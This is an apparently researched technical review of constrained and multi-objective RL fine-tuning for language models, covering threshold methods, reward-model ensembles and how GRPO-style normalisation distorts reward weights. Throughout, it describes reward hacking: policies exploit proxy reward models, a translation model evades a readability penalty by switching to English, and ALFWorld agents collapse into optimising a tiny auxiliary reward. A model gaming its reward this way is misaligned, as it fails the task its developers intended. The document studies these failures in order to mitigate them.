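| Method | What it maximises | Condition on each score |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | At least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Exactly its proxy point |
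| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | At most its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the weighted squared distances from the proxy points | None |

Closeness is the negative of the KL divergence between the policy and the original model. Making it the main objective means the policy should move away from the original model only as far as it needs to reach the thresholds.

The first three methods learn their multipliers during training. In μ-PPO, the weight on a score shrinks towards zero once the score is above its threshold, but the score can keep rising if another objective pushes it up. In ξ-PPO, the weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down. The combined advantage with $N$ constraints is

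$$A = \left(N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\right)A_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i A_i,$$

where $A_0$ is the advantage for closeness, $A_i$ the advantage for score $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. A squashing function keeps each weight between 0 and 1 in μ-PPO and between −1 and 1 in ξ-PPO, because unbounded multipliers made training unstable.

Suppose METEOR is below its threshold with a weight of 0.9, and intent is above its threshold with a weight of −0.4. Closeness then gets a weight of $2 - (0.9 - 0.4) = 1.5$. If METEOR and intent both stay far below their thresholds, their weights approach 1 and closeness stops influencing training, as brevity did in the earlier example of thresholds that no policy could meet.

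### What the comparisons found

Each method ran for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. PPO with a fixed weighted sum served as the baseline. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the best weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The intent score in μ-PPO went past its proxy point and kept rising, which may explain the gap. All-PPO did worse, probably because it tries to raise the scores and hold them down at the same time. In one run its multipliers swung widely. Moskovitz and colleagues say that such swings are worse for thresholds in the middle of a score's range, and that is where a proxy point is likely to be.

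Lowering both thresholds by 10 per cent made ξ-PPO improve faster at first but level off at a lower quality. Raising them by 10 per cent led training to push the scores past the useful range, which reduced quality. Jointly estimated thresholds also gave better results than separately estimated ones. In a longer test with three seeds and three times as many training steps, ξ-PPO held up better than the fixed weights, which had been tuned for the shorter run.

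These differences are small. The final scores plotted for PPO and ξ-PPO lie roughly between 0.64 and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score also doesn't mean that a reply is good. In one sample conversation, a speaker is upset because New York University rejected them. The dataset's reply offers sympathy, while ξ-PPO's is "What did you do?"

### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Finding the joint proxy point took ten training runs before the constrained run could start. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried an approach that needs less compute, adjusting the thresholds during a single run with the Nelder-Mead algorithm. For two scores, the algorithm keeps three pairs of thresholds. The program trains towards each pair with ξ-PPO and measures the quality there, then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two. If the better pairs of intent and METEOR thresholds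 are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20), and the worst is (0.42, 0.14), the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.24). Depending on the result, the algorithm goes further in that direction or tries a pair closer to the midpoint.

The search achieved strong results in 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ξ-PPO and its ten preliminary runs. One search found the highest peak of the fitted surface, but another ended at a lower one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that few pairs of thresholds are achievable in this task, so the starting pairs may already have included a reasonable one.

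More scores would make the search harder. With $N$ scores, the algorithm starts from $N+1$ sets of thresholds, and each attempt may use up to an eighth of the training steps. With seven scores, testing the eight starting sets could take the whole run. Each attempt also requires a measurement of real quality, which in practice might mean pausing training to ask human evaluators.

The search for thresholds gives some of the most direct evidence that they depend on each other. When the search started from random thresholds, it produced pairs that the policy couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Moskovitz and colleagues solved this by starting close to the original model's scores.

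### Does correlation explain the difference?

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between the scores significantly affects where the proxy points are. Their results show that the best thresholds depend on each other, but this could happen in at least two ways, and only one requires the scores to be correlated.

The first is that one score rises when training pursues the other. Suppose two scores, $a$ and $b$, both start at 0, and quality falls with

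$$(a - 0.6)^2 + (b - 0.6)^2.$$

The best value for both $a$ and $b$ is 0.6. If training on $a$ alone leaves $b$ at 0, quality peaks at $a = 0.6$. If each increase in $a$ also raises $b$ by half as much, quality peaks at $a = 0.72$, because going past 0.6 still brings $b$ closer to its best value. If each increase in $a$ lowers $b$ by half as much, quality peaks at $a = 0.24$. The best pair of values is the same in all three cases, but the separate proxy points are correct only in the first.

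The other is that the scores have a combined effect on quality. Suppose that a reward for detail and a reward for politeness each make answers longer, and that adding $n$ words changes quality by

$$\frac{n(200 - n)}{10{,}000}.$$

The policy does best with 100 extra words when trained on either reward alone, and the gain is 1. If the developer sets each threshold at the score reached with 100 extra words, the policy trained on both rewards adds 200 words and gains nothing. This can happen even if polite answers are no more detailed than others and the two scores are uncorrelated.

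To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change the correlation between the two scores while keeping the measure of quality the same. Moskovitz and colleagues studied only one pair of scores and didn't vary their correlation.

The estimate of the joint peak is uncertain too. None of the runs used to fit the surface trained on both scores, so the surface has to interpolate between models trained on METEOR and models trained on intent. None of those runs reached the peak either. The surface is a polynomial of degree 10 in two variables, which has 66 coefficients and is flexible enough to fit noise. The better results with joint thresholds suggest that the surface was useful, but they don't show that correlation between the scores shaped it.

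### When the same score means different quality

Even with a single reward model, holding the score at a threshold may not keep quality steady. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this using language models as reward models. Their "gold" model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement and labelled 30,000 examples. They used these examples to train smaller proxy models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, then trained Alpaca-7B against each proxy.

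For the constrained version, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall, and used the most cautious of these points as the threshold. The constraint kept the proxy score near the threshold, as intended, but the gold score continued to change.

The thresholds depend on each other because a proxy score mixes quality with error. Suppose the score is 3.0, of which 2.5 reflects quality and 0.5 is an overestimate. The policy can move to responses with a quality of 1.5 and an overestimate of 1.5 without changing the score. A constraint on the score doesn't prevent this, so the outcome depends on the rest of the training objective. When a developer adds a second reward model, the policy may reach the same first score with a different quality, in which case the old threshold no longer marks the right place to stop.

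Dai, Chen and colleagues trace much of the error to unfamiliar text. They compared responses produced during training with the original model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91 per cent of pairs when a response contained only tokens that were plausible given the proxy's training data, but on only 58.10 per cent when it contained an implausible token, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The share of responses with implausible tokens grew during training.

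BSPO, the method proposed by Dai, Chen and colleagues, assigns the lowest possible value to implausible tokens and leaves other values unchanged. It addresses the errors directly rather than seeking a score at which to stop, and it achieved the highest gold score with all three proxies. However, they used only one reward model at a time and left combinations to future work. They also ran the constrained method as a baseline, and may have tuned it less than BSPO.

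### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Another response is to train for many possible versions of the true reward at once. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy $P$ and the true reward $R$ have a correlation of $r$ across the behaviour of a reference policy. They use a Max-Min method to search for the policy that does best under the worst reward with that correlation to the proxy.

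If both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, every such reward has the form

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ has the same average and standard deviation and is uncorrelated with $P$. The worst $Z$ is lowest for the responses that the new policy favours for reasons other than their proxy score. Liu and colleagues show that the worst average reward is then

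$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses.

Suppose the reference policy gives four responses equally often, with proxy scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the correlation is 0.4. One new policy gives only the two responses that score 1, each half the time. Its average proxy score is 1 and $\chi^2$ is 1, so its true reward is at least 0.4. Another policy always gives the first response. Its average proxy score is also 1, but $\chi^2$ is 3, and its true reward could be as low as −0.90. A threshold on the proxy score would treat the two policies as equally good.

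Liu and colleagues compared Max-Min with an earlier method, ORPO, which subtracts a simpler penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the language model experiment, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy score and one with 8 billion supplied the true score. With $r$ set to 0.4, the worst-case reward was −0.10 for Max-Min and −1.84 for ORPO, but ORPO did better on the true score, at 16.51 compared with 16.32 for Max-Min. Tuning gave each method an advantage on the measure where it won, because Liu and colleagues chose Max-Min's $r$ by its worst-case result, while ORPO's tuning uses the true reward. A developer wouldn't normally have the true reward, and wouldn't know $r$ either.

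The correlation in this method is between a proxy and the truth, so it doesn't measure how two reward components affect each other. A variant called Linear Max-Min comes closer by treating the true reward as a sum of known features with unknown weights. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic, where the proxy combined speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. When the true reward used the same features, the worst-case result was 0.20 for Linear Max-Min and −0.06 for ordinary Max-Min. When the true reward used commuting time instead of speed, Linear Max-Min fell to −0.12 and ordinary Max-Min stayed at −0.06. Allowing for uncertain weights therefore helps only if the list of features is right. The language model experiment had only one score, so they didn't use the linear variant there.

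### When reward models make the same mistakes

Two reward models that learn from similar data or start from the same base model may overrate the same responses. Suppose a helpfulness model and an accuracy model both give higher scores to a confident tone. A policy can then meet both thresholds with a confident wrong answer, and the second constraint adds little protection. Raising either threshold also pushes the policy further towards the shared mistake, so a level that was safe with one model alone may be too high with both.

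Agreement between reward models that make the same mistakes is weak evidence that a response is good. Suppose two models each label responses as good or bad, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 4 per cent of the time and both are right 64 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the second model is also wrong in 70 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong 14 per cent of the time and both are right 74 per cent of the time. They are then wrong in about 16 per cent of the cases where they agree, which is hardly better than the 20 per cent error rate of one model.

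The same problem limits ensembles, in which several reward models score each response for the same quality. If $n$ models have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging four models with independent errors reduces the variance to 25 per cent of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the variance only to 70 per cent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 60 per cent.

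In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed two more cautious ways of using an ensemble. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models. Neither helps when every model makes the same mistake. If four models all give a bad response 9 points, the lowest score is 9 and the disagreement is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

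Later experiments support that conclusion. Dai, Chen and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models and report that overoptimization still occurred with ensembles. They attribute this to shared errors on unfamiliar responses. The training curves fit this explanation, but they don't show how often the four models made the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues also included an ensemble in their language model experiment:

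| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |
| Max-Min | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |

Ranking the three trained policies by proxy score gives the reverse of their order by true score. The ensemble gained the most on the proxy and the least on the larger model's score. All three still improved on the reference policy, so the ensemble's training was inefficient but not harmful. The larger model is itself a reward model and may share some of the proxy's mistakes, in which case the table understates the problem.

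Reward models for different qualities can also overlap. The helpfulness model for *Llama 2* predicted safety judgements almost as well as the safety model did, so the two scores evidently had a lot in common. This doesn't show whether they also shared errors.

### Are "orthogonal" components independent?

*Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) divides the reward into four components that Paunova calls orthogonal: correctness, structure, format, and broader requirements such as safety and tone. Three annotators compared pairs of responses on each component separately. Paunova argues that dividing the reward this way makes it harder to exploit, because a policy gains little from gaming the structure score if correctness is scored independently.

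All four scores come from the same network, however. A model with 7 billion parameters reads the prompt and response and turns them into a list of numbers, $h$. Each component then calculates its score as

$$R_i = W_i \cdot h + b_i,$$

with only 4,097 parameters of its own. If the shared network misreads a response, all four scores can be wrong together.

The training loss doesn't require the weights $W_i$ to be perpendicular, and perpendicular weights wouldn't guarantee uncorrelated scores. Suppose $h$ has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 3 and 1, and two components use the perpendicular weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Each score has a variance of 4 and their covariance is $3 - 1 = 2$, so their correlation is 0.5.

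Paunova says that the components produce uncorrelated signals and refers to an experiment that varied their number:

| Components | Correlation between components | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 41.2% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 58.7% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 55.2% |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. A correlation of 0.35 is lower than the alternatives, but it isn't zero. The table shows that splitting the reward helped, but not that lower correlation was the reason, since six components had a higher correlation than two and still achieved a slightly better result.

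The full method reached 73.8 per cent, partly because it combines the components differently. It gives a response a reward of −5 if the fourth score is below 0.7. Otherwise, it multiplies a weighted sum of correctness and structure by a factor that rises with the format score. The effect of better formatting on the reward therefore depends on the other two scores. If their weighted sum is −1, raising the factor from 0.8 to 1 lowers the reward from −0.8 to −1, so training discourages good formatting. The paper doesn't describe any rescaling that would keep the scores positive.

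The success rate also fell as the number of constraints in an instruction rose. The trained model satisfied 89.4 per cent of instructions with one or two constraints, 76.8 per cent with three or four, 58.2 per cent with five or six, and 34.1 per cent with seven or more. If the model had a 93 per cent chance of meeting each constraint, independent of the others, it would satisfy about 60 per cent of instructions with seven. That assumption roughly fits the first two figures. The larger drop suggests that constraints interfere with one another, although long lists may also contain harder constraints.

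A correlation of zero between the scores wouldn't establish the independence that Paunova's argument needs. If errors are unrelated to true quality, the covariance of two scores is the covariance of the true qualities plus the covariance of the errors. For example, correct answers might tend to be less well formatted, giving the true qualities a covariance of −0.3. If the errors had a covariance of 0.3, the scores would be uncorrelated even though their errors were correlated. A positive correlation between the scores wouldn't establish that they share errors either, because responses that are good in one way may also be good in others.

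Paunova reports how accurate each component is, from 79.6 per cent for structure to 91.3 per cent for format, but not how often the components are wrong about the same response. Researchers could check this on the existing data using the annotators' separate labels. For use in training, they would have to repeat the check on responses from the trained policy, where Dai, Chen and colleagues found reward models to be least reliable.

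## How can reward normalisation change the force of a constraint?

GRPO standardises the scores within each group of responses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. When the reward has several components, an implementation can standardise their sum or standardise each component before adding them. The same multiplier gives a constraint a different force in each case.

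### What the total leaves out

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate the first order with two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one of the rewards, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other response earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO turns both pairs into advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71, so satisfying two requirements gets no more credit than satisfying one. (Liu and colleagues calculate the deviation by dividing by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$, as in the formula given earlier, would turn both pairs into −1 and 1.)

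GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them. When two responses have totals of 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, and their advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, they differ on both rewards. Each reward then contributes −0.71 to one response and 0.71 to the other, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

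GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, can still erase differences between responses. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also all zero, although Liu and colleagues state otherwise. The second set of scores is 1 minus the first, so the standardised values have opposite signs and cancel.

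Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores in *BalCapRL*. They trained models to describe images, with rewards for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good language. An accurate but incomplete caption can have the same total reward as a complete one with mistakes, and GRPO then treats the two alike. This complaint is weaker than the one about totals of 1 and 2, because a developer who maximises the sum has chosen to count those captions as equally good, and any method faithful to that choice would treat them alike. In the earlier example, the second response is better by the developer's own measure, and standardising hides the size of the difference.

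### From nominal to effective multipliers

A learned multiplier makes the problem worse because it changes during training. If the program adds first, each response gets the mixed score

$$S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k,$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $C_k$ the cost for constraint $k$, and $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_k$ their multipliers. Subtracting the group average from $S$ subtracts it from every component. Each component's distance from its average is its standard deviation $\sigma$ times its standardised score $Z$. Dividing by the deviation of the mixture, $\sigma_S$, therefore gives the advantage

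$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,Z_k.$$

Girgis and colleagues derive that, in their method, Constrained GRPO, the effective multiplier on constraint $k$ is $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$. A constraint that varies little within the group therefore has little force. Because $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, raising one of them also changes the effective value of all the others.

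Consider a group of 16 responses in which eight solve the task and one of those eight breaks a rule. The task reward has a deviation of 0.5 and the violation a deviation of 0.24. If both multipliers are 1, the constraint has about half the force of the task, although the developer asked for equal weights. With the task's multiplier kept at 1, raising the constraint's has these effects:

| Multiplier on the constraint | Deviation of the mixture | Effective multiplier, task | Effective multiplier, constraint |
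|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 3.77 | 0.13 | 1.03 |

Quadrupling the multiplier doubles the constraint's force and halves the task's. Quadrupling it again barely increases the constraint's force but removes most of the task's remaining force. A second constraint in the same group would lose force in the same proportion as the task.

The shared divisor preserves the ratio between the other components within a group, but it changes the balance between prompts. A group without violations keeps an effective task multiplier of 1 throughout, so at a multiplier of 16 its task signal is more than seven times as strong as that of the group in the table. The divisor also weakens or strengthens these components relative to GRPO's KL penalty, which the program doesn't standardise.

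If the program standardises first, the advantage is

$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k,$$

and each effective multiplier equals the nominal one. Girgis and colleagues scale their multipliers to add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the rest, but the group's deviation no longer affects by how much. GDPO's final division brings back a divisor that depends on every weight. It is the same for all prompts in the batch, however, so it doesn't shift the balance between them.

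### When the most variable reward wins

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed standardising rewards separately before GDPO, in *MO-GRPO*, but without the division across the batch. They prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Separate standardisation makes both about 0.71.

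A reward with a large standard deviation isn't necessarily important, since the variation may be mostly noise. In one test, a policy chose among 50 actions and received three rewards based on the same underlying value, with noise levels of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first, which made it harder to learn. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

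The main experiments trained language models to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on Japanese:

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
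| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, and the GRPO model eventually avoided them by writing in English. In the Chinese version of the task, the share of Llama's translations that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent with GRPO but fell to 5.6 per cent with MO-GRPO.

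Ichihara and colleagues solved most of this without separate standardisation by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. Only 1.2 per cent of GRPO's outputs were then not in Chinese, compared with 0.6 per cent of MO-GRPO's. When GPT-4o-mini judged the translations, GRPO's won 71.5 per cent of comparisons with the original model's, and MO-GRPO's won 74.0 per cent.

One of the Japanese results is also hard to interpret. MO-GRPO's version of Qwen2.5-3B won 88.8 per cent of comparisons with the original model, but its accuracy score hadn't changed and its readability score had risen by only 0.01. The judge must have preferred something that neither score captured, so this result isn't evidence of a better balance between accuracy and readability.

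Another experiment combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, about the same as before training. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two equally important rewards conflict.

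They also warn that equal weights may be wrong when one goal matters more than another, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable. Standardising each reward separately removes accidental weighting, but the developer still has to decide how much weight each reward should have.

### When the easiest reward wins

Choosing the weight may not be enough if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. In the last two rows, the length reward also required a correct answer.

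| Model | Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GRPO, conditioned length | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GDPO, conditioned length | 57.7% | 12.3% |

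GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but with the ordinary length reward neither method improved on the original model's accuracy. On the smaller model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO, whose accuracy started falling again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model by reducing the weight on length. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

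They attribute this to the difference in difficulty. In GDPO's case, I think standardisation is also partly responsible. Once 15 of the 16 answers in a group are short enough, the remaining one has a standardised length score of −3.87. A weight of 0.25 only reduces this to −0.97, about as much as a wrong answer loses when half the group is correct. The penalty grows as overlong answers become rarer, so a lower weight has more to offset.

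Their remedy is to gate the easier length reward on the harder correctness reward, so that a short answer earns the length reward only if it is correct. With the ordinary rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both total 1. With the conditioned reward, a short correct answer totals 2, a long correct one 1 and any wrong answer 0, so the policy can no longer make up for a wrong answer by being brief. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward then steadily relaxed the length limit. However, this scheme gives the policy no incentive to keep wrong answers short, and more answers went over the limit.

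Ye and colleagues condition a reward in the opposite direction, giving the language reward only if the caption's length is within a set range around the reference caption's. Their full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score for correctness and completeness from 43.3 to 50.8, but this gain comes from new rewards, the length condition and separate standardisation together.

GDPO's advantage was smaller on two other tasks. In the first, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.81 per cent with GDPO and 30.18 per cent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.66 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.33 per cent with GRPO. In the second task, programming, Liu and colleagues rewarded passing tests, staying within the length limit while passing every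 test, and running without errors. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, both methods passed 65.6 per cent of tests, but 15.8 per cent of GDPO's answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 19.3 per cent of GRPO's.

Standardising rewards separately can't fix a poor set of rewards. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without answer keys, using one reward for agreeing with the model's other answers and another for confidence. When they added the rewards before standardising, confidence contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as agreement. Standardising them separately removed this imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240. It remained stable for longer only after they also penalised large changes to the 2 per cent of tokens that contributed most to its loss of variety.

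### The two orders with learned multipliers

Girgis and colleagues tested both orders while training adjusted the multipliers. In their simplest task, an agent with a battery that needs recharging crosses a grid to reach a goal, and lava covers a fifth of the squares. The limits allowed violations 1 per cent of the time. Adding first pushed the violation rates almost to zero early in training, even though the learned multipliers were small. Standardising first let the rates rise towards the limits and gave more consistent results across five runs.

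With fixed weights and the scores added before normalisation, a lava weight of just 0.01 was enough to almost eliminate steps onto lava. This is probably because an untrained agent seldom reaches the goal. In a group where no attempt succeeds, only the penalties differ, and the division in normalisation cancels their weight.

In a driving simulation, a 3-billion-parameter model that can interpret images had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and go in the right direction, each with a target of 99 per cent. On scenes recorded from real traffic, its overall score out of 1 was 0.651 before reinforcement learning. Training raised the score to 0.743 when the program added the reward signals before standardising them, and to 0.774 when it standardised each signal before adding them. With the second method, the car stayed on the drivable area in 92.8 per cent of scenes, better than the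 alternatives but still below the target. On harder synthetic scenes, PPO with learned multipliers scored 0.536 and Constrained GRPO scored 0.516.

The third experiment used GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The main reward was for short answers, while correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer were constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes:

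| Size | PPO with multipliers | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, adding first | Constrained GRPO, standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3B | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7B | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The last two columns are the fairest test of the order, and standardising first gained 5 to 16 percentage points. The comparison with GDPO also changes the objective, from a plain multi-reward one to learned constraints. At the largest size, the model that standardised first wrote answers averaging 257 tokens, against 120 for adding first and 127 for GDPO. The constraint required this trade of brevity for correctness. PPO was about as accurate, but its answers were longer and it also had to train a value function.

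### What separate standardisation optimises instead

The Lagrangian puts a price on each violation. Separate standardisation puts the price on each standard deviation, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. The group of 16 shows the difference when both multipliers are 1:

| Response | Number in the group | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, standardising first |
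|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task, keeps the rule | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Fails the task, keeps the rule | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Solves the task, breaks the rule | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

Under the stated Lagrangian, the last response earns 1 for the task and loses 1 for the violation, so it is worth the same as a failure. Adding the two signals before standardising keeps them equal. Standardising each signal before adding makes the violating response worth far less than a failure, because a single violation in 16 responses has a standardised score of 3.87. If eight of the 16 had broken the rule, each violation would have had a standardised score of only 1.

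A lone violation in a group of $G$ responses scores $\sqrt{G-1}$, so sampling 64 responses instead of 16 would raise its score from 3.87 to 7.94. A false alarm scores the same as a real violation when it is the only flagged response in its group. If a checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 will contain at least one false alarm.

For large groups, we can work out which objective the update follows. Let $p$ be the policy's violation rate on one prompt. Separate standardisation divides the gradient of $p$ by the deviation of the violations, and

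$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

The policy therefore lowers the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ across prompts, while the multiplier still responds to the average of $p$. Cutting the violation rate on a prompt from 2 to 1 per cent lowers the transformed value by 0.083. Cutting it from 50 to 49 per cent lowers it by only 0.020, although both changes prevent the same number of violations. This may suit a developer trying to eliminate the last few violations, but if the goal is to keep the average rate under a limit, training may give too little weight to the prompts that produce most of the violations.

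A fixed scale would avoid the distortion, because the program would still optimise a Lagrangian, only with rescaled multipliers. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's average and deviation on old translation data, then used those values for every group. This also prevented the model from exploiting the readability score, though results were slightly lower than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group. However, the right scale differs between kinds of text, and they report that this made training unstable.

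### How a tiny reward took over

In the grid experiment, a weight of 0.01 acted like a much larger one. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied the same effect in language model agents, where it destroyed the policy. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure. Wang also rewarded them for predicting what they would observe next, adding 0.1 times the change in their prediction score at each step. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 points per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

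Early in training, all the attempts in a group often fail. Their returns then differ mainly through the prediction reward $\lambda s_i$, where $s_i$ is the attempt's total change in prediction score and $\lambda$ the coefficient. Standardising cancels the coefficient, as it did the multiplier in SAFETY-GRPO:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

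A small penalty for invalid actions also varied between attempts, so the cancellation is exact only when the prediction reward provides nearly all the variation.

Wang's software strengthened the effect by standardising individual steps, up to 200 per group. A single value can lie up to 14 standard deviations from the mean in a group of 200, but only 1.5 in a group of four. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached 5 to 9. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't shrink these advantages, and the policy still collapsed.

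All eleven runs that kept this reward and ordinary GRPO failed. The ALFWorld agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem in theories of the mind, which asks why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't shut itself in a dark room. Removing the division after the collapse did not restore the policy.

### Changing or removing the division

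Wang then varied how training used the prediction signal. These are the results for Qwen3-4B from one run of each version, tested on 140 games:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, subtracting the average without dividing | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, subtracting the average without dividing | 57.9% |
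| Prediction reward, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward standardised separately | 27.9% |
| Imitating correct predictions in a separate loss | 68.6% |
| Imitating shuffled predictions in a separate loss | 81.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit. Standardising each reward separately, as in GDPO, also prevented the collapse, but the agent did worse than without the prediction reward. A second run with separate standardisation reached 32.1 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the matching run without the prediction reward. The coefficient no longer cancels when rewards are standardised separately, but the program still magnifies a small reward before applying the coefficient.

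Fading out the prediction reward early in training kept the policy working, but a slower fade came too late. Wang also tried other ways of calculating advantages. Training did not collapse with PPO, with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, or with REINFORCE++, which divides by the deviation of the whole batch. It did collapse with GiGPO, which compares individual steps but still divides by a group's deviation. These results support Wang's diagnosis that dividing by the group's deviation causes the collapse, although each test was a single run.

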